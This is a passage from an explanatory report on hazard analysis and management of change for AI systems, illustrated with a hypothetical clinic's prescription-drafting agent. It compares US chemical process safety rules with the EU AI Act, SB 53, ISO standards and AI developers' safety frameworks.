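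CAST is biased in the other direction. Its investigators examine managers after every accident, so they will nearly always find something that managers could have done better. In a fairer comparison, investigators would have access to the companies behind a sample of the 68 incidents and would assess which changes would have prevented each one, and at what cost. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their small, public sample as a quantitative benchmark.

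### What an investigator needs

A team can do much of this preparation before anything goes wrong. The constructed clinic would need at least the following:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, with times | Did the hospital's letter reach the model? | The clinic saved only the final draft |
| The exact model version, instructions and settings | Would the same agent make the mistake again? | The supplier has replaced the model |
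| What the pharmacist saw, and for how long | Why did approving the draft seem reasonable? | The software didn't record which documents she opened |
| Interviews with pharmacists, managers and the supplier's staff | What did each of them believe, and why? | They have left, fear for their jobs or work for another company |
| Earlier complaints and near misses | Had anyone seen the problem before? | Different departments hold the reports |

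The exact version matters because a newer model may behave differently under the same name. Even the right version may not repeat the mistake, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. If it makes an error once in a thousand attempts, the investigator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, as the Therac-25's manufacturer should have recognised. The investigator also can't rely on the model's own account of why it chose the old dose, which may be plausible but have little to do with the real cause.

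Cruise downloaded the car's data, but Koopman found no mention of a methodical way to preserve the vehicle's configuration, communication logs and other technical evidence. The clinic should decide in advance who will freeze the logs and ask the supplier to keep the old model available. To protect patients' privacy, it also needs rules on who may read the logs and when to delete them.

Investigators should interview people soon after the incident and make sure they know they won't be punished for describing an ordinary shortcut. The remote staff at Cruise could have explained the "minor" label the next morning, but after several weeks of news coverage they would have found it harder to separate what they knew that night from what they had heard since.

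The handbook recommends that the investigating team be independent of the managers responsible for the group involved and report to someone above them. A small clinic may have nobody suitable, so a pharmacist from another clinic could lead. Neither the supplier's model nor the clinic's staffing should be investigated only by the organisation responsible for it.

It is hard for investigators to be independent and also have access to the evidence. Cruise's investigators had access to its staff and records, but Cruise was paying them. Koopman was independent but had to work from their reports, one of them heavily redacted. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. A deployer can avoid part of this problem by writing access to evidence into its contract with the supplier before an accident, when both sides have less to lose. If evidence is still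 missing, the investigators should leave the question open in their findings instead of filling the gap with "model error" or "human error".

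## Keeping the analysis current and making it a requirement

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the team finished the analysis. If the constructed clinic's supplier replaces the model a week later, the worksheet will look the same but some of it may be wrong. Chemical plants have the same problem with new pumps, catalysts and control software, and since 1992 US law has required their operators to deal with it.

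### What a chemical plant must do

The US process safety rule applies to any process that holds at least a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. It also covers most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the text of the rule on the government's eCFR site, lets an operator use what-if questions, a checklist, HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree or "an appropriate equivalent methodology" for the hazard analysis. STPA isn't listed because it is newer than the list, but an operator could argue that it is equivalent.

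The table shows the main duties and how the constructed clinic might adapt them.

| Duty | Chemical plant | Clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Team | People with expertise in engineering and operations, including an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the method | The engineer, a pharmacist who approves drafts, and someone trained in HAZOP or STPA |
| Content | Past incidents, human factors and the consequences if controls fail | Past wrong doses, the pharmacists' workload and what happens if their check fails |
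| Follow-up | Resolve each recommendation, record how, and tell the affected staff | Give each requirement an owner and a date, and tell the pharmacists |
| Start-up | Resolve the recommendations before bringing in the chemicals | Resolve them before the agent handles real requests |
| Revalidation | Update the analysis at least every five years | Update it at least once a year |
| Management of change | Review a change before making it | Review a new model, instruction, tool, permission or user group before it goes live |
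| Records | Keep every version for the life of the process | Keep every version for as long as the agent is in use |

Five years is too long to wait before revalidating the analysis of an AI system, whose model may have been replaced several times by then. Revalidation is necessary even if the clinic reviews every change, because thirty small edits to the agent's instructions could each be harmless but together produce an agent very different from the one the team originally analysed.

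The rule exempts a "replacement in kind" from review, meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new pump that delivers the same flow at the same pressure might qualify. Nobody can write a specification that covers everything the clinic relies on a language model to do, such as noticing an odd letter or referring a worried patient, so the clinic should treat every new model version as a change, even though the supplier may describe it as equivalent to the old one. The rule's guidance already lists "computer program revisions" among the changes that need review.

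According to the guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit. At the clinic, an engineer might tell the agent to write shorter summaries during a busy holiday week and forget to remove the instruction. An expiry date on every temporary instruction would prevent this.

### Which changes should reopen the analysis

The team doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis after every change. If it has numbered its hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, it can find the entries that the change affects and start there. For the constructed clinic, the rules might be:

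| Change | Example | What to reopen | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model, or updates it under the same name | Every scenario that depends on what the agent notices, omits or refers | Pharmacist, doctor and manager |
| Instructions | The agent must keep its summaries under 20 words | Scenarios about what the pharmacist sees | Pharmacist and engineer |
| Tool | The agent can now send messages to patients | The table of unsafe control actions, with new rows for sending a message | Doctor and engineer |
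| Permission | The agent can approve some renewals itself | The control structure and everything that follows from it | Doctor, pharmacist and manager |
| User group | Care homes start sending requests for their residents | The losses, and the HAZOP of request intake | Doctor and manager |

The clinic should also reopen the analysis when conditions change for the people around the agent, such as when a pharmacist leaves or a manager shortens the target time for a decision, even if the software stays the same.

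The rule requires a procedure for authorising changes but doesn't specify who signs. Its guidance suggests that for a minor, well-understood change, an authorised person can review a checklist. For a complex one, it suggests a hazard evaluation approved by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. At least one signatory should have no target that depends on the change going ahead, and should be able to refuse approval.

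Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Hospitals may start sending letters more slowly, or pharmacists may gradually spend less time on each draft. The clinic can catch these by writing down the assumptions behind its analysis and deciding in advance what measurement would reopen it:

- **Checking time:** a proper check takes about 90 seconds. Reopen the analysis if the typical time falls below 60 or rises above 100.
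- **Wrong doses:** the agent gets no more than one dose in a thousand wrong. Reopen it if a monthly sample suggests a higher rate.
- **Hospital letters:** nearly all letters arrive within four days. Reopen it if more than one in twenty takes longer.
- **Referrals:** a doctor answers before the patient's medicine runs out. Reopen it after any case in which this doesn't happen.

These limits are invented, and a real clinic would need to set its own from a few weeks of measurements.

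### A change review for the prescription agent

Suppose the hypothetical clinic's supplier announces that it will withdraw the current model in 60 days and offers a newer one. The process safety rule lists five things to consider before any change, and the clinic can use them as headings for a one-page review.

| Heading in the rule | The clinic's answer |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The supplier is withdrawing the old model. The new one scores higher on the supplier's tests, none of which involves repeat prescriptions. |
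| Effect on safety | The clinic ran the new model on 3,000 past requests and found no wrong doses. It referred half as many requests to doctors as the old model did. Its summaries were longer, and pharmacists took 110 seconds to check a draft instead of 90. |
| Changes to procedures | Schedule a fourth pharmacist. For the first month, a doctor also reads a sample of the requests that only the old model would have referred. |
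| Time needed | For two weeks the new model drafts in the background and nobody acts on its drafts. It then handles a tenth of requests for two weeks. The clinic decides by day 40. |
| Authorisation | The lead pharmacist, a doctor and the manager must all agree. |

The new model did better than the old one on the supplier's tests and made no errors on the clinic's, but it would overload the pharmacists. The old model drafted 800 renewals a day, about as many as three pharmacists could check, and referred 200 requests to a doctor. The new model refers only 100 and drafts 900 renewals, which take 27.5 hours to check at 110 seconds each. Three pharmacists work a total of 24 hours a day, so they would have to hurry, as in the busy-queue scenario. The new model would also send 100 fewer patients a day to a doctor, and some of those patients may need one.

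Finding no errors in 3,000 requests is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand. But checking all 3,000 drafts would take a pharmacist 75 hours at 90 seconds each. Software could compare each drafted dose with the dose the clinic now knows is right, so the pharmacist would only need to check the drafts that differ.

The deadline is also a hazard. If the clinic rejects the new model on day 40, it has 20 days to find another or prepare to process 1,000 requests a day by hand. Its contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee a long enough overlap between models and the option of going back to the old one.

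### What the law requires of AI

The closest European counterpart to the process safety rule is the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can choose to follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must follow a structured process to identify "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, using sources such as past incidents and near misses, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies.

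The code's provisions on change are stronger than those on finding hazards. A developer must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. It must update its report to the regulator if one of these conditions occurs, or if further training, new tools or new uses significantly change the risk. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even if nothing has triggered an update.

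The code also describes how a company can divide responsibility for these risks. The executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The clinic needs the same separation when it approves a change.

However, the code doesn't name a hazard analysis method. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" methods to model how each risk could lead to harm, and the glossary defines "state-of-the-art" as going beyond best practice. A company could argue that either STPA or a workshop where experts write down attack scenarios qualifies. The code also requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail.

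The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes and AI in some regulated products. *Article 9*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate and reduce these risks, test the system, and continue this process throughout the system's life. Design changes come first, then other safeguards, then information and training, much as in Leveson's ranking of controls.

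A provider could meet this duty with a HAZOP or an STPA, but Article 9 doesn't mention either. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In the hypothetical clinic, the provider could make the summaries clearer and warn that checking takes 90 seconds, but it couldn't hire another pharmacist. A risk assessment that covers only these risks might therefore overlook the managers, whom an STPA would include.

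These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that amendments adopted this year moved the start date to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that it complies, which the code of practice can't provide. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out.

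The standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. It has a clause on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations, and an annex of examples, but its introduction leaves specific methods to other standards or regulations. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a team that uses STPA would have to add an estimate of probability. The comment period in Germany ended on 11 November, according to the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

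California's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, requires less. A large developer of frontier models must write, follow and publish a framework that explains its approach to safety, including how it incorporates recognised standards. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that developers must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The public can therefore see a company's method, but a company that identifies hazards through informal discussion can comply by describing that approach honestly.

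None of these three laws and codes requires a HAZOP, an STPA or a choice from a list of recognised methods. The EU code comes closest because it requires a structured process and written scenarios, but unlike the chemical rule, it does not require someone on the team to know the method.

### Technical standards that go further

Engineering standards are more specific about methods, but a company has to follow them only if a law, regulator or contract requires it. SAE's J3187 gives recommended practices for carrying out STPA, and its newer J3307 sets requirements for it. Both help a company that has already chosen STPA, but neither requires anyone to choose it.

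The most relevant standard for learned systems is the car industry's ISO 21448, which deals with vehicles that cause harm without any part failing, for example when a camera works properly but the software misreads an unusual scene. It requires developers to identify and evaluate these hazards. An annex shows how to do this with STPA, but developers can use other methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI inside road vehicles and covers safety analysis of the AI and its training data.

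ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety for AI in any industry. Functional safety means making sure that safety-related equipment does its job and fails safely. The document is a technical report, which contains information rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified against it.

A carmaker that adopts ISO 21448 must carry out a structured hazard analysis of its AI. No equally specific standard covers a clinic's prescription agent or a company's coding agent.

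### How the leading developers say they find hazards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all begin with dangerous abilities. In the September 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind analysed how a model could cause severe harm, then worked out the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in that harm. It tests its models for those abilities.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. The three abilities that qualified concerned biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These criteria concentrate effort on the worst outcomes, but they exclude serious harms that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI lists such areas separately for further research.

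Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required its staff to map the most likely and serious threats, including who might act, how, and which of the model's abilities they would need. Since 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports that explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. This is the closest of the three to a loss scenario, because it covers the safeguards and the model together.

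None of these documents names HAZOP, STPA or FMEA as its way of finding hazards. Starting from a model's abilities makes sense for misuse, since a model that can't help design a weapon poses little danger of that kind, whatever the company's procedures. It works less well for hazards that arise inside the company. No test of a model's abilities would show that a shutdown needs too many approvals, or that nobody is responsible for the rules for an automatic safeguard. The study of a generic developer identified both problems. The companies could keep their current approach for misuse and add an STPA of how they use their own models.

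### Britain's safety and nuclear regulators

HSE explains that British health and safety law already covers AI because it sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. Employers must assess the risk wherever AI affects health and safety at work, and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". The assessment should include cyberattacks. HSE wants companies to manage AI risk like any other risk, and it is funding research on how relying on AI affects people's judgement in high-hazard industries.

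This lets employers choose a method that suits the system. It also means that an employer with an AI-guided vehicle in its factory can't look up which kind of analysis an inspector will accept. The method HSE's own researchers proposed doesn't settle this, but the guidance HSE is preparing may.

Nuclear regulation is more cautious. The safety consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees Britain's nuclear sites. The report warns that the lack of a specification and the opacity of AI decisions make hazard analysis "very difficult". Testing can compensate only partly, for the same reasons.

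Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including the people and the monitoring around the AI, before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component. The clinic's team took this approach.

For management of change, the report also distinguishes models that keep learning while in use from models that stay fixed after training. A model that keeps learning changes continually, so its operator would have to show in advance that every possible change is safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases and assumes that a nuclear site would use a fixed model. The clinic could reasonably require the same. Adelard also expects ordinary commercial software to contain more and more code written by language models, so a site may acquire AI-written code through a routine software update.

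The report contains advice to the regulator and isn't regulatory policy. Many proposed nuclear uses of AI are in design and maintenance, where people have more time to check an output than when running a reactor.

### Whether to make hazard analysis compulsory

The main argument for requiring hazard analysis is that the people who would pay for it are often not the ones who would be harmed without it. A supplier gains customers by releasing its model a month earlier, and a patient who receives a wrong dose may never learn that the clinic skipped a review. Voluntary analysis also tends to stop when a company is under pressure, which is when it is most useful. The chemical industry had HAZOP for nearly three decades before American law required process hazard analysis, and the law came only after several disasters.

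Lack of expertise is the most immediate obstacle. Chambers and colleagues surveyed industrial users of AI and found large differences in how much respondents knew about the systems and how to assure them. So many early respondents answered "don't know" or "not sure" that the researchers added these as standard options. One company reported using GPT-4 to write safety documents, and it listed managers' reviews as a control but no method of assurance. If a law required every such company to complete an STPA next year, there wouldn't be enough people to lead the analyses.

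The chemical rule eases this problem in several ways. It gave operators five years to complete their first analyses, starting with the processes that mattered most, and required a quarter of the analyses to be finished by May 1994. The guidance lets small businesses use simpler methods. It also suggests that a trade association could write a general analysis for a common type of plant and have each member adapt it. Clinics that use the same prescription agent could share an analysis in this way, as long as each one checked its own staffing, records and referral times.

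A rule requiring up-to-date hazard analysis can allow for fast releases by matching the depth of review to the change. A developer that changes its model every week can't hold a week of workshops each time, but it could use a checklist for small changes and reserve a full review for new abilities, tools or permissions. Deciding which changes are small is difficult, but automatic tests on a fixed set of cases can help by flagging unexpected differences. If a company releases changes faster than it can find out what they do, it is reasonable for the rule to slow it down.

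Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. Under the process safety rule, an operator must give the analysis team whatever information it needs, even if it is secret, and may ask the team to sign confidentiality agreements. This works because the operator usually has the information. But the clinic's supplier has most of the information about the model, and the clinic can't order the supplier to disclose it. A similar duty for AI would have to cover suppliers too. They should have to disclose known weaknesses, relevant test results and planned changes, but they wouldn't need to hand over the model's internal workings.

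If hazard analysis is required, the hardest problem to avoid is people doing it only to satisfy the rule. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to a hazardous unit. By then, the process safety rule had required hazard analyses to address the location of a plant's buildings for more than a decade. AI developers could produce equally useless paperwork, and produce it faster, because a language model can fill in the worksheet. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the rules only delayed the problem. Requiring another document would strengthen that complaint.

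A narrow duty would answer part of it. The chemical rule applies only above a threshold quantity, and according to the guidance, a small company can reduce its risk by keeping less of the chemical on site, possibly below the threshold. The threshold for chlorine is 1,500 pounds, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, but they warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold. Training compute is also a poor guide to the danger of a particular deployment, because an error by a small model that approves prescriptions can kill someone.

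A better threshold would depend on what a system can do without a person's approval, how badly it could hurt someone, and how many people it could affect before anyone could stop it. A company could then stay below the threshold by giving its agent less authority, which would also reduce the hazard.

The evidence doesn't justify making any one method compulsory, since nobody has shown that STPA or HAZOP finds more real hazards in AI systems than the alternatives. The American rule lists accepted methods and allows an equivalent, which would suit AI better. The choice of method matters less than the duties to include someone who does the work, resolve every finding and review changes before they take effect. An inspector can check all three by talking to the pharmacists, asking what happened to a few recommendations, and comparing the date of the last model update with the date of its review.
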